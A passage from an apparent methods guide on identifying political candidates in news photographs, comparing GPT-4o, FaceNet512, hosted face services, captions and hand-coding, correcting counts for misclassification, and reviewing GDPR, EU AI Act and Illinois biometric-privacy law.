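| Olaf Scholz (SPD) | 117 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

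Achmann-Denkler and colleagues write that GPT-4o had higher precision and recall than FaceNet512 for every candidate in stories. Their figures support this only for recall; FaceNet512 had higher precision for all five candidates. GPT-4o found about 532 of the 585 appearances and wrongly labelled about 83 other pictures. FaceNet512 found about 339 but made only about 7 wrong labels.

GPT-4o's higher F1 did not improve every comparison between candidates. Laschet actually appeared 1.9 times as often as Baerbock. GPT-4o's labels gave a ratio of 2.1 and FaceNet512's gave 2.2, so both overstated the difference.

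The gap between the models was much smaller in posts, which had more polished photographs. FaceNet512 even did better for Scholz, with an F1 of 0.93 compared with 0.90.

The low recall for Baerbock in stories could reflect a model that works less well on women, but she also often wore a face mask and may have chosen a different style of picture. The test cannot separate these explanations because she was the only woman among the five. In posts, however, FaceNet512 found 76% of her appearances and only 71% of Lindner's, which suggests that her sex was not the only reason for the errors.

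The researchers also compared ways of counting the people in a picture, using 193 stories and 145 images from posts. GPT-4o's macro F1 was 0.86 for stories and 0.93 for posts, while Google Cloud Vision scored 0.58 and 0.44. Part of this gap arises because the researchers asked GPT-4o for the number of people in focus, while Google's software counted everyone it could detect, including people in the background.

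For their study of the campaign itself, the researchers used the human labels to identify candidates and GPT-4o to count people. Candidates appeared alone in 33.5% of the stories on their own accounts, but in 12% of those on their parties' accounts.

### Whether GPT-4o would do as well on news photographs

The test favoured FaceNet512 in one respect, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave it the best macro F1 on the same labels they used to score it. The same threshold would probably give a lower score on new pictures. However, a newer face recognition network might have narrowed the gap.

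GPT-4o had more information than FaceNet512, which compared only faces. It received the whole picture along with the candidate's name and party. Instagram stories often have text on top of the picture, and a campaign poster or a caption with Baerbock's name could have helped GPT-4o recognise her behind a mask. Such text is useful if it is right, but it means GPT-4o's score does not measure face recognition alone. A researcher could measure the effect of the text by covering it in a sample of pictures and running the test again. Achmann-Denkler and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4o's training data had included some of their pictures.

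The test differs most from a news archive in how often the candidate appears. Just over half of the test stories showed the candidate. Suppose instead that a candidate appears in 100 of 10,000 news photographs, and that both models make errors at the same rates as on the stories.

| | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 1,485 | 6% |
| FaceNet512 | 58 | 99 | 37% |

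GPT-4o produces so many wrong labels because it falsely identified the candidate in 15% of the stories that did not show them, compared with about 1% for FaceNet512. Its error rate may be lower on news photographs, since party colours and slogans in the campaign pictures could have caused some of the errors. But asking GPT-4o about one candidate across a whole archive is unlikely to give an F1 near 0.9.

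GPT-4o looks more useful for checking names already given in a caption. In Berg and colleagues' sample, about two-thirds of the people named in captions were in the picture. If GPT-4o made errors at the same rates on such a sample, its precision would be about 92%. The researcher should leave the caption out of the request, because the model might otherwise repeat the name without recognising the face.

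A narrower search is also cheaper. Achmann-Denkler and colleagues paid about one cent for a typical request, and each request covered one candidate. At that price, asking about 50 candidates in each of 10,000 pictures would cost $5,000. A face search service can compare a face with all 50 candidates in a single request.

The study tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so its scores are a poor guide to current multimodal models, which are much more capable in general. A newer model could recognise more candidates, but it could also refuse to answer more often. Researchers should test a newer model on their own labelled pictures before using it.

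### Refusals and company rules

When Achmann-Denkler and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name the person in a picture, it usually refused. It generally answered yes-or-no questions about a named candidate, but in a few cases it refused these too, even though the picture was a clear portrait. Some of the candidate appearances it missed were therefore due to its safety training rather than difficulty recognizing the face.

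These refusals are deliberate. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, reported in 2023 that in its own tests, its first GPT-4 model with vision refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. Anthropic told developers in 2025 that its Claude models refuse to name people in pictures.

The terms of use can change even if the model does not. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, once banned all customers from using them to identify people by their faces. In May 2024, it published new terms that specifically banned facial recognition by or for US police departments, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. A researcher should check the current terms before sending any pictures. A researcher should also count refusals separately for each candidate, because if a model refuses more often for one candidate than for another, that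 candidate will seem to receive less coverage.

### What happens when a service changes or closes

Companies can change a hosted service without their customers noticing. Bhargava and Kornhauser found that Microsoft's software failed to identify Clinton in the Senate portrait in July 2016 but could name her by June 2018. Rekognition's celebrity recognition changed on 26 August 2021, when AWS announced fewer errors and a longer list of people (*Amazon Rekognition improves the accuracy of celebrity recognition, adds new attributes*, 2021).

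Such improvements can create false trends. Suppose a candidate appears in 100 news pictures every month, and a researcher processes the pictures as they come out. If an update raises recall from 60% to 80%, the monthly count will jump from 60 to 80. Coverage will seem to have grown by a third, even though it has not changed. The researcher can avoid this by saving the pictures and processing them all at the end, with one version of the software.

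Some companies let customers choose a model version. Microsoft, for example, released face recognition models in 2019, 2020 and 2021 and had customers specify which one they wanted. Achmann-Denkler and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o identified by its date, and chose a setting that reduces random variation in its answers. Both choices help other researchers repeat the work, but only while OpenAI offers that version.

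If a company withdraws a service, nobody can repeat analyses that used it. This has already happened to any study that used Google's celebrity recognition. Microsoft plans to close the service that includes its celebrity recognition on 25 September 2028. Bhargava and Kornhauser's project would already be hard to repeat, because it also used Microsoft's estimates of emotion.

An open-source model such as FaceNet512 avoids this problem, since researchers can keep a copy and run it years later. But they also need the pictures, which Achmann-Denkler and colleagues couldn't publish because of copyright, and the stories are no longer on Instagram. They did publish their labels, prompts, code and the models' outputs, so other researchers can check the calculations, but without the pictures they can't easily test a newer model on the same data.

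Anyone using a hosted service should record the date, version and threshold, and keep the raw scores so that others can try a different threshold. AWS recommends that customers retest Rekognition periodically because changes to the service may alter its results. The simplest way is to resend the same set of hand-labelled pictures at regular intervals and check whether the results differ, which would show that the software has changed.

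## How the choice of method changes findings about news coverage

An imperfect method can still give a fair comparison if it makes the same errors for every outlet and candidate, but unequal errors can produce false differences. In a hypothetical case, two news sites each publish 10,000 pictures, and each shows the same candidate 1,000 times. A researcher who relies on file names to identify the candidate finds 640 of these pictures at the first site and 400 at the second. The first site seems to have shown the candidate 1.6 times as often, although coverage was equal.

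Collecting ten times as many pictures would leave the ratio at 1.6, and the smaller margin of error would make the false result look more certain. The gap is realistic, since Kwak and An's figures for CNN and Fox News differed by the same amount.

Comparing two candidates within each site is safer. If a site's file names identify the same share of each candidate's pictures, the ratio between the candidates will be correct even when both totals are too low. But a site might give descriptive names to its own photographers' files and leave agency pictures with only numbers. If its photographers follow only one of the candidates, that candidate's share of the coverage will seem larger than it is.

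Wrong names can also distort a study of smiles. Imagine two sites that each show a candidate smiling half the time. The first site's labels are all correct, but a fifth of the pictures labeled as the candidate at the second site show a rival, who smiles in only 20% of them. The second site's measured rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%, so it seems to choose less flattering pictures. The same errors could hide a real difference. If the second site actually showed the candidate smiling 57.5% of the time, its measured rate would be 50%, matching the first site's.

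TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) show in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that labelling errors can create apparent effects, though researchers often assume they only make real ones look smaller. They used Perspective, a program that rates how toxic a comment is, on 448,000 comments from news sites. It was right 92% of the time, but it wrongly rated comments as toxic more often when the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Comments with more likes seemed slightly less toxic when Perspective labelled them, but there was no detectable relationship when people did.

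TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies that used software to classify text. Although 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, only one corrected its results for classification errors.

### Politicians' expressions on news sites in 2016

In *Slanted images*, Boxell (2018) studied whether news sites choose more flattering pictures of the politicians their readers support. Boxell collected the sites' front pages for each day from September 2015 to April 2017 from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These pages contained over a million images. After discarding pictures in which software detected no eyes, Boxell used Microsoft's face recognition service to look for politicians and kept matches with a confidence of at least 0.5. This left 79,761 faces of 61 politicians from 92 websites.

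Microsoft's emotion software then scored each face. Boxell subtracted the scores for anger, sadness, contempt, disgust, surprise and fear from the score for happiness, which gave a favourability score between about −1 and 1. To measure each site's politics, Boxell used how often supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton shared its links on Twitter. This scale runs from −1 for a wholly pro-Clinton audience to 1 for a wholly pro-Trump one. In simplified form, the statistical model was:

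favourability = site average + politician average + γ × (site's partisanship, for Republicans only) + error

The site average adjusts for sites that publish more smiling pictures of everyone, and the politician average adjusts for people who smile more. The second adjustment is needed for Trump, whose expressions were also more negative than Clinton's in the debates and in the candidates' own headshots. The remaining term, γ, measures slant, which is how much more favourably a site shows Republicans, relative to Democrats, as its audience becomes more Republican.

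Boxell estimated γ at 0.16. A site with an entirely pro-Trump audience would therefore score Republicans 0.16 higher, relative to Democrats, than a site with an evenly divided audience. The result changed little at stricter match thresholds:

| Minimum match confidence | Faces | Estimated slant (γ) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79,761 | 0.161 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 69,714 | 0.168 | 0.025 |
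| 0.7 | 48,787 | 0.165 | 0.026 |
| 0.8 | 13,977 | 0.140 | 0.055 |

The finding about which politicians the sites showed was less stable. At a threshold of 0.5, the estimated Republican share of faces was 8.2 percentage points lower on a site with an entirely pro-Trump audience than on one with an evenly divided audience. At 0.7, the estimated difference was 4.6 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The stricter threshold may have removed wrong names that created part of the pattern, or correct matches that supported it. Boxell gave no error rates from hand-labelled faces, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

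The later version of the study gave more attention to who appeared. Boxell (2021), in *Slanted Images*, described the collection as nearly one million images and reported these shares of politicians' pictures:

| | Trump | Clinton |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal sites | 40% | 14% |
| Conservative sites | 30% | 25% |

Liberal sites gave more space to Trump than conservative sites did, and conservative sites gave more space to Clinton than liberal sites did. *Bias in news coverage during the 2016 US election* (Boxell, 2021), a summary for economists, adds that Trump's share on liberal sites rose by about half after he secured the nomination, but did not rise on conservative sites.

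False matches matter less for Trump and Clinton than for politicians who rarely appear. The 2018 data include 145 faces labelled as Robert Byrd, a senator who died in 2010, more than the 129 labelled as Richard Durbin, then the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate. Some of the Byrd labels could be correct, because sites sometimes publish old photographs, but many of the faces probably belong to other people. The slant finding does not depend on the rarer politicians. When Boxell used only Trump and Clinton, γ rose to 0.21.

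The number of faces also varied between sites. NBC News had 5,692 and CNN had 204, but NBC News almost certainly did not show politicians 28 times as often. Boxell warned that the Wayback Machine does not save sites at random, that sites can block it, and that some downloads failed. The model reduces this problem by comparing politicians within each site, but it cannot compensate for having too few pictures. *The New York Times* had fewer than 125 faces, and Boxell ranked its pictures as favouring Clinton over Trump more than those of any other site, including the openly Democratic Daily Kos. The newspaper's score was −0.42, with a margin of error (two standard errors) of more than 0.5, so its ranking is unreliable.

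### Members of Congress on cable news

In September 2026, Dietrich and colleagues published a study of how CNN and Fox News showed women in Congress between 2011 and 2021. They used 695,464 one-minute television segments, each with a picture and closed captions. The segments came from a search for words such as "woman", "girls" and "female", so they do not represent all cable news. The researchers looked in them for 953 people who had served in Congress during those years.

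Transcripts could not replace face recognition in this study. A transcript can show that a congresswoman spoke, but not whether she was on screen, alone or beside someone else. Names can also be ambiguous. The researchers give the example of Mike Rogers, a Republican congressman from Alabama who for several years served in the House with a Michigan Republican of the same name.

Dietrich and colleagues report that congresswomen appeared in 51.6% of split-screen pictures of two legislators but only 32.6% of pictures of one legislator. They conclude that the networks disproportionately put women in split screens. But a picture of two people has two chances to include a woman. If women were 32.6% of the people shown and the networks paired legislators at random, about 55% of the pairs would include at least one woman. Counting people instead of pictures removes the gap:

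| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators shown alone | 73,756 | 152,311 | 32.6% |
| Legislators shown in split screens | 33,182 | 73,172 | 31.2% |

By this count, split screens were slightly less common in congresswomen's appearances than in congressmen's. The study's experiments on how viewers react to split screens do not depend on these figures.

The names assigned to faces are also uncertain. The software scored each face on television against a legislator's official photograph and against photographs of 20 celebrities of the same gender, with their heads at similar angles. The researchers accepted the legislator's name if the score for the official photograph was above the upper limit of a 95% range, which was the celebrities' average score plus 1.96 standard deviations. They repeated this for all 953 legislators.

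A 95% rule is far too loose when each face is compared with 953 legislators. If the scores follow a bell curve, a stranger's score will exceed the upper limit for a given legislator about 2.5% of the time, so each stranger would be wrongly matched to about 24 legislators. The appendix describes no correction for the number of comparisons and no rule for choosing between several matches.

The published counts suggest that the software did not perform that badly. It found three or more legislators in only 4% of the pictures. However, it found at least one in 46%, which seems high for television selected by words such as "woman" and "girl". The direction of the score is also unclear. In the researchers' example, a higher score means that two faces are less alike, but their rule accepts a name when the score is high. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but another team would need to know which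 direction is correct to repeat the matching.

Dietrich and colleagues do not report precision or recall for hand-labelled television pictures. Their first check compared each legislator's official photograph with itself and with photographs of celebrities. Almost any system should match two copies of the same file, so this check does not test whether the software can recognise a legislator in a different picture.

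The researchers' second check used more than 120,000 transcripts from the two networks. They matched transcripts to closed captions, identified which legislators were speaking, and assumed the speaker was on screen if the picture contained any face. Women again appeared more often than their share of seats in Congress, and disproportionately in split screens. The agreement supports the first result, although the choice of segments about women could explain it. It supports the second less, because counting pictures instead of people would create the same gap with either method. Neither check measures how often the software named the wrong legislator.

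### Combining text, faces and hand-checking

Text and face recognition often fail on different pictures, so a study can use each to check the other. One practical procedure is:

1. **Save the evidence.** Keep each picture with its address, caption, alt text and headline. Decide whether a reused photograph counts once or every time it appears.
2. **Shortlist names from the text.** Search all the text for the candidates' names, including common spellings and surnames alone. At this stage a wrong name does little harm, because the next step can reject it.
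3. **Verify the faces against the shortlist.** Compare each detected face only with the candidates named in that picture's text.
4. **Search for candidates the text left out.** Compare the remaining faces with the full gallery, using a stricter threshold.
5. **Send disagreements to a person.** These include a named candidate whom the software cannot find, a recognised face whose name is not in the text, and one name matched to two faces.
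6. **Hand-check a random sample for each outlet and each candidate.** Include pictures that the procedure left unlabelled, and hide its answers from the people checking.

Comparing a face with a shortlist of two or three names produces far fewer false matches than comparing it with a full gallery, so the researcher can use a looser threshold in step 3 and find more faces that are turned away or partly hidden.

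Step 5 could create a lot of work, because captions often name people who are not in the picture, and in those cases the software will often be right to find no match. If there are too many disagreements to check, a researcher can have a person review only the pictures that contain an unidentified face large enough to recognise, and use the random sample to estimate what this misses.

Rafe and Das (2026) used a similar design in *Counting the Uncounted* to count Texas car crashes involving pregnant people. A search for word patterns in 5,018,079 police reports found 6,840 possible cases, and an AI model confirmed 5,333 of them. To estimate how many cases the search had missed, Rafe and Das also ran the model on 499,306 of the reports that the search had not selected. People then checked a sample without seeing the model's answers. The corrected total was 5,467, with a 95% interval of 5,306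 to 5,577.

The word search alone would have overstated the number of cases by a quarter. Checking only the reports it found would have corrected the false alarms but not found the missed cases. Similarly, checking news pictures labelled with a candidate's name measures precision, but finding missed appearances requires checking pictures without that label too.

A simple random sample can be inefficient when a candidate rarely appears. If the candidate is in 1% of pictures, a person would have to check about 10,000 to find 100 appearances. Even then, the margin of error on a recall of 80% would be about 8 percentage points. Sampling labelled and unlabelled pictures separately and scaling up each result is more efficient.

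For example, an outlet might have 1,200 pictures labelled with a candidate's name and 8,800 without it. A person checks 300 of the labelled pictures and finds the candidate in 279, then checks 600 of the others and finds the candidate in 19. Scaling these rates up to all 10,000 pictures gives about 1,116 correct labels and 279 missed appearances, or roughly 1,395 appearances in total.

### Correcting a count for known errors

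A researcher who already knows a method's error rates can correct a total with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how it works. Applied to news pictures, it uses four quantities:

- **q** is the share of pictures labelled with the candidate's name.
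- **p** is the true share of pictures that show the candidate.
- **Se**, the sensitivity, is the share of pictures showing the candidate that the method labels correctly. It is another name for recall.
- **Sp**, the specificity, is the share of pictures without the candidate that the method correctly leaves unlabelled.

The labelled pictures consist of correct labels and false ones:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

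Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If a method labels 12% of the pictures, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, then:

p = (0.12 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.79 ≈ 0.139

The candidate therefore appears in about 13.9% of the pictures. In a collection of 10,000, that is 1,392 pictures, rather than the 1,200 counted from the labels. The method would correctly label 1,114 of those 1,392 pictures and falsely label 86 pictures that don't show the candidate, for a total of 1,200.

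The correction also works for the two hypothetical news sites if the researcher measures each site's error rates separately. File names labelled 6.4% of the pictures on one site and 4% on the other. Assuming no false labels, dividing these figures by the sites' sensitivities, 0.64 and 0.40, gives the correct 10% for both. Dividing both by the average sensitivity of 0.52 would give 12.3% and 7.7%, and the false ratio of 1.6 would remain.

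The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the denominator is then zero. In that case, the method is equally likely to label a picture whether or not the candidate is in it, so the labels contain no information about p. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, warns that the correction also becomes unstable and its margin of error can grow sharply when the denominator is close to zero.

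Even an accurate method can give unreliable estimates for candidates who appear in few pictures. If the method labels only 0.5% of pictures with a candidate's name and its specificity is 0.99, the corrected share is below zero. A small error in the specificity can also change the result substantially. With 1.2% of pictures labelled and a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.99 gives a corrected share of 0.25%, but 0.995 gives 0.88%, about three and a half times as much. For such candidates, it is better to have a person check every label.

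Error rates measured on one collection of photographs may not apply to another. A sensitivity measured on sharp agency portraits will be too high for small pictures of rallies, so the corrected total will be too low. A researcher should also use the same unit throughout, because a specificity measured for individual faces does not apply to whole pictures. A picture of ten strangers has ten chances of a false match.

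The corrected result's margin of error depends on the size of the hand-checked sample. If the 0.80 and 0.99 in the example came from a random sample of 1,000 pictures, 139 of which showed the candidate, Rogan and Gladen's formula for uncertainty would give a 95% interval of about 12.3% to 15.5%.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that this type of interval performs poorly and that several alternatives treat the error rates as known exactly. Edwards and colleagues suggest a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from both the collection and the hand-checked pictures and recalculates the result each time.

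A small hand-checked sample can leave the corrected figure almost useless. Edwards and colleagues corrected a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants had tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV.

The formula corrects a total but does not identify which labels are wrong, so it cannot remove other people's smiles from a candidate's average. TeBlunthuis and colleagues offer free software for studies of how one measurement relates to another, such as how smiles relate to a site's politics. The software uses a hand-labelled sample to model the errors as part of the analysis.

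### Comparing the methods

The figures below come from different collections and use different measures, so they show what kind of errors to expect but not how the methods rank.

| Method | What it can find | Typical error | Cost | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image URLs | Candidates named in the file name | Misses many appearances, and the share missed can vary by outlet | Almost nothing | High, if researchers save the addresses |
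| Captions | People named in the caption | About a third of the people named were not in the picture in one sample | Low | High, if researchers can share the captions |
| Face recognition on the researcher's computer | People in the gallery whose faces are clear enough | Missed 30% of labelled faces in single CNN frames; about one name in five was wrong on Japanese news | Computing time and a checked gallery | High, with the same model, gallery, threshold and pictures |
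| Hosted face service | People in the researcher's gallery or on the company's list | Depends on the service, version and threshold | About $50 for 24,279 pictures in a 2018 study | Low, because the company can change or close the service |
| Multimodal model | Candidates it recognises and agrees to identify | GPT-4o found 91% of appearances in Achmann-Denkler and colleagues' stories, but wrongly said yes for 15% of stories without the candidate | About one cent per candidate per picture with GPT-4o | Limited to the time the company offers that version |
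| Hand-coding | Anyone the coders can recognise | Coders usually agree, but masks and distant faces cause errors | About three years of full-time work for two million pictures | Good, with a clear manual and saved pictures |
| Combined procedure | Candidates found through text or faces | The researcher measures it for each outlet and candidate | Computing time plus hand-checking | High, if researchers save the pictures, models and human decisions |

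A study that counts appearances needs similar recall across outlets and candidates, or a separate correction for each. Image URLs alone are a poor choice for comparing outlets because outlets name their image files so differently. A study of facial expressions can miss more pictures, but it needs high precision, and the pictures it finds must show a similar mix of expressions to those it misses. Face recognition could bias the results if it recognises calm, front-facing portraits more easily than pictures of a candidate shouting at a rally. Researchers can check for this by comparing expressions in the hand-labelled pictures that the software found with those in the pictures it missed.

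## The law on recognising politicians' faces

In the European Union and Illinois, taking a politician's name from a caption raises few legal problems, but identifying the same person by comparing faces can require an exemption or their consent.

### When a photograph becomes biometric data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person. A news photograph labelled "Annalena Baerbock" is therefore personal data, whether the name came from a caption, a file name or face recognition. Anyone who keeps it needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as a legitimate interest or, for a public university, a task in the public interest.

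Biometric data is a narrower category with stricter rules. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection in research, divides the definition in Article 4(14) into four conditions. The data must be personal, result from "specific technical processing", relate to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Under Recital 51, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, photographs are biometric data "only when processed through a specific technical means" that allows someone to be uniquely identified or authenticated (VeraSafe, *Recital 51 Protecting sensitive personal data*). Ireland's government told the Oireachtas, the country's parliament, in 2018 that collecting and printing a plain JPEG photograph for the Public Services Card did not fall under the stricter rules.

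In a study of news photographs, downloading a picture and reading its URL create no biometric data. Drawing a box around a face probably doesn't either, because detection alone cannot tell one person from another. The legal position changes when software computes an embedding to compare with a gallery. The lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in his commentary *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* that the test is whether the processing aims at unique identification.

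Hand-coding creates no biometric data, because a person who names politicians by eye does no technical processing. A multimodal model is harder to classify. When a researcher asks GPT-4o whether Baerbock is in a picture, the model may never produce a separate face embedding, but it does process the image by technical means, and its answer can confirm her identity. The cautious course is to treat such a request as biometric processing.

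Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely, unless one of ten exceptions applies. It also covers data that reveals political opinions, so text labels can fall under it too. This rarely matters for candidates, who make their party known by standing for it. But a caption that names a woman in the crowd at a Green rally may reveal political views that she has never made public.

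Bystanders matter even more in face recognition, because the software has to compute an embedding of a face before it can label it "unknown". *Bridges*, a 2019 English High Court case, concerned police cameras in Cardiff whose software compared passers-by with a watchlist and almost immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match. The court held that the police had still processed the biometric data of everyone scanned. The Court of Appeal reversed other parts of the ruling in 2020, but not this one. The case concerned police data law, which defines biometric data in essentially the same way as the GDPR, so a researcher should assume that the GDPR protects every face the software compares.

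### Public data, research and journalism

The exception that seems to fit politicians best is Article 9(2)(e), which covers data that people have "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the person must have intended, by a clear affirmative act, to make the data available to the general public. A candidate who publishes an official portrait meets this test for that portrait.

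It is doubtful that the candidate has also made an embedding public, so a project that relies on this exception alone has a weak legal case. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, took the view in its 2023 guidelines on police face recognition that publishing a photograph does not make public the biometric data that someone could extract from it. The exception has some force for candidates, because they want voters to recognise them and an embedding of a famous face arguably reveals little that the portrait doesn't. This reasoning doesn't extend to the people standing behind them, and most news photographs come from photographers rather than the people shown.

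Article 9(2)(j) suits a university better. It allows processing that is necessary for scientific or historical research, public-interest archiving or statistics, but only on the basis of EU or national law. German federal law, for example, allows researchers to use such data without consent if their interests considerably outweigh those of the people concerned. Article 89 adds safeguards, including a duty to use no more personal data than necessary for the research. Researchers studying candidates seldom need to identify bystanders.

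The researcher also has to show that face recognition is necessary, which is difficult if they could answer the question almost as well with captions. It would help to show that file names identify candidates much more often at one outlet than at another, or that captions miss many appearances in a hand-checked sample.

Under Article 85 of the GDPR, each EU country has to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Where necessary, countries can exempt journalism and "academic, artistic or literary expression" from much of the regulation, including Article 9. The exemptions differ between countries, so the same newspaper archive project could be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

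The Court of Justice interprets journalism broadly. In *Buivids* (2019), a man had filmed officers in a Latvian police station and posted the video on YouTube. The court held that this could count as journalism even though he was not a professional journalist, provided his sole purpose was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. It added that not everything people publish online is journalism.

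### A gallery of 50 candidates under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems and applies in addition to the GDPR. Its first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and breaking one can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the bans, but the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice gives the final interpretation.

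The EU AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security camera footage. The European Commission compares such scraping to a vacuum cleaner, taking in as much as possible. Collecting pictures only of specific people or a pre-defined group is targeted, so a gallery of 50 named candidates falls outside the ban.

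The news photographs are riskier than the gallery. If a researcher downloads every picture from ten news sites and stores an embedding of every face, in case the study later needs more politicians, the collection could be used to find anyone who appeared in those pictures. Under the guidelines, a database counts as a facial recognition database if it can be used for face recognition, even if it is temporary or has another purpose.

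The ban might still not apply, because it covers only scraping done by an AI system, and an ordinary download script is not one. But the Commission warns against building a database group by group when the result would be the same as untargeted scraping. Deleting the embeddings of unmatched faces right after the comparison avoids most of this risk.

The act also bans systems that categorise people by biometric data to infer their political opinions. The Commission's example is a system that analyses faces in social media users' photographs to guess their politics and send them targeted political messages. Software that recognises Baerbock and then looks up her party in a list of candidates is different, because the party comes from the list. A program that guessed a rally-goer's party from facial features would be banned unless the research exemption applied. Sorting people by their clothes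 or accessories does not count as biometric categorisation, but a record that a named person wore a party badge could still count as data revealing a political opinion under the GDPR.

The ban on real-time remote biometric identification applies only to law enforcement in physical places open to the public, so it doesn't cover a search of online news photographs. But other remote identification systems are "high-risk" under the act, which gives their providers and users duties such as risk management and human oversight.

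The legal definition covers identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Searching news photographs for 50 candidates fits this definition quite well. A provider can avoid the high-risk rules by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a product that tracks politicians' appearances and moods might count as profiling.

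The law regulates verification more lightly, but the legal term is narrower than the technical one. The Commission describes verification as checking that people are who they claim to be. When software checks a caption against one portrait, the candidate has not claimed an identity or presented themselves to a camera, so the exclusion for verification may not cover caption checks.

Systems that infer emotions from faces are also high-risk, and the act bans them in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Under Recital 18, detecting a smile or a frown counts as emotion recognition only if the software uses it to infer an emotion. A study that counts smiles may therefore avoid these rules, but one that scores happiness and anger, as Boxell's did, would need the research exemption.

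The AI Act's high-risk rules for biometric systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026, and the new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

The act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption probably covers software that a university builds only for its own study of news coverage, but it probably does not cover Rekognition, even when a scientist uses it, because Amazon developed it to sell to all kinds of customers. The Commission stresses that exempt research must still comply with data protection law.

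The press has no similar exemption. The guidelines list freelance journalists among the professionals who must meet the act's duties when they use face recognition.

### Illinois and scans made from photographs

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, covers identifiers such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of "hand or face geometry". Before collecting one, a private organisation must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a policy for deleting the data, and it may not sell or otherwise profit from the data. People can sue organisations that break these rules.

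The act excludes photographs. Technology companies argued that this also excluded measurements taken from photographs, partly because the act's separate definition of "biometric information" leaves out information derived from excluded items. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a case about Google Photos, a federal judge in Chicago rejected this argument. The judge held that the exclusion covered the photograph itself, but that a scan of face geometry could fall under the act however Google had made it. Judges in cases against Shutterfly and Facebook reached similar conclusions.

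On 30 September 2026, a judge allowed a lawsuit over the faceprints in Apple's Photos app to continue, but removed one of the three groups of people on whose behalf it was brought (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). The judge held that encrypted data in the cloud still counted as Apple's. Each faceprint in Photos is a list of 128 numbers, much like the embeddings that researchers use to recognise politicians.

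A 2024 ruling is more favourable to people who scan crowds. In *Zellmer v. Meta*, a man who had never used Facebook sued over the "face signatures" it had computed from pictures of him that his friends uploaded. Facebook computed a signature for each face to check whether it matched a user. The federal appeals court for the western United States held that the act did not cover these signatures, because Facebook could not use them to identify him.

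A bystander in a news photograph is in a similar position, and the result is almost the opposite of the English court's in *Bridges*. But courts in Illinois do not have to follow the decision, and it depended on evidence about what Facebook's signatures could do. The same defence might fail for a researcher who stores bystanders' embeddings, because the researcher could match them with names later.

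The act has no exception for public figures, journalism or academic research. It exempts state and local government agencies, contractors working for them, and financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law. Federal judges have applied the financial exemption to several private universities, including DePaul, because the universities handle student loans. The act generally applies only when the relevant events took place mainly in Illinois, which is hard to determine for online pictures.

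In *Cothron v. White Castle*, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan was a separate violation, so damages could grow with every scan. Under an amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024, repeated collection of the same identifier from the same person by the same method now counts as one violation. According to Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision*, each person can recover $1,000 if the organisation was negligent and up to $5,000 if it broke the law intentionally.

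On 1 April 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the limit also applied to cases already under way when the amendment passed. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* describes one plaintiff who alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans. Those scans could have been worth $7.5 million under the old rule, but he could now recover at most $5,000 for them.

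For news photographs, the change limits the risk from candidates far more than the risk from bystanders, because a senator who appears in 3,000 pictures now counts once, while each different bystander still counts separately. In the earlier worked example, 95,000 of the 100,000 faces belonged to people outside the gallery. If 1% of those faces belonged to 950 different people protected by the act, damages for negligence could reach $950,000.

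### The Clearview AI cases

Clearview AI uses the same basic technique as a study of candidates, but its gallery can include anyone with a picture online. It collects photographs from public websites, computes embeddings of the faces and lets customers search for a face. Each match includes links to the pages where the pictures appeared, and those pages can reveal the person's name, relationships and political affiliations.

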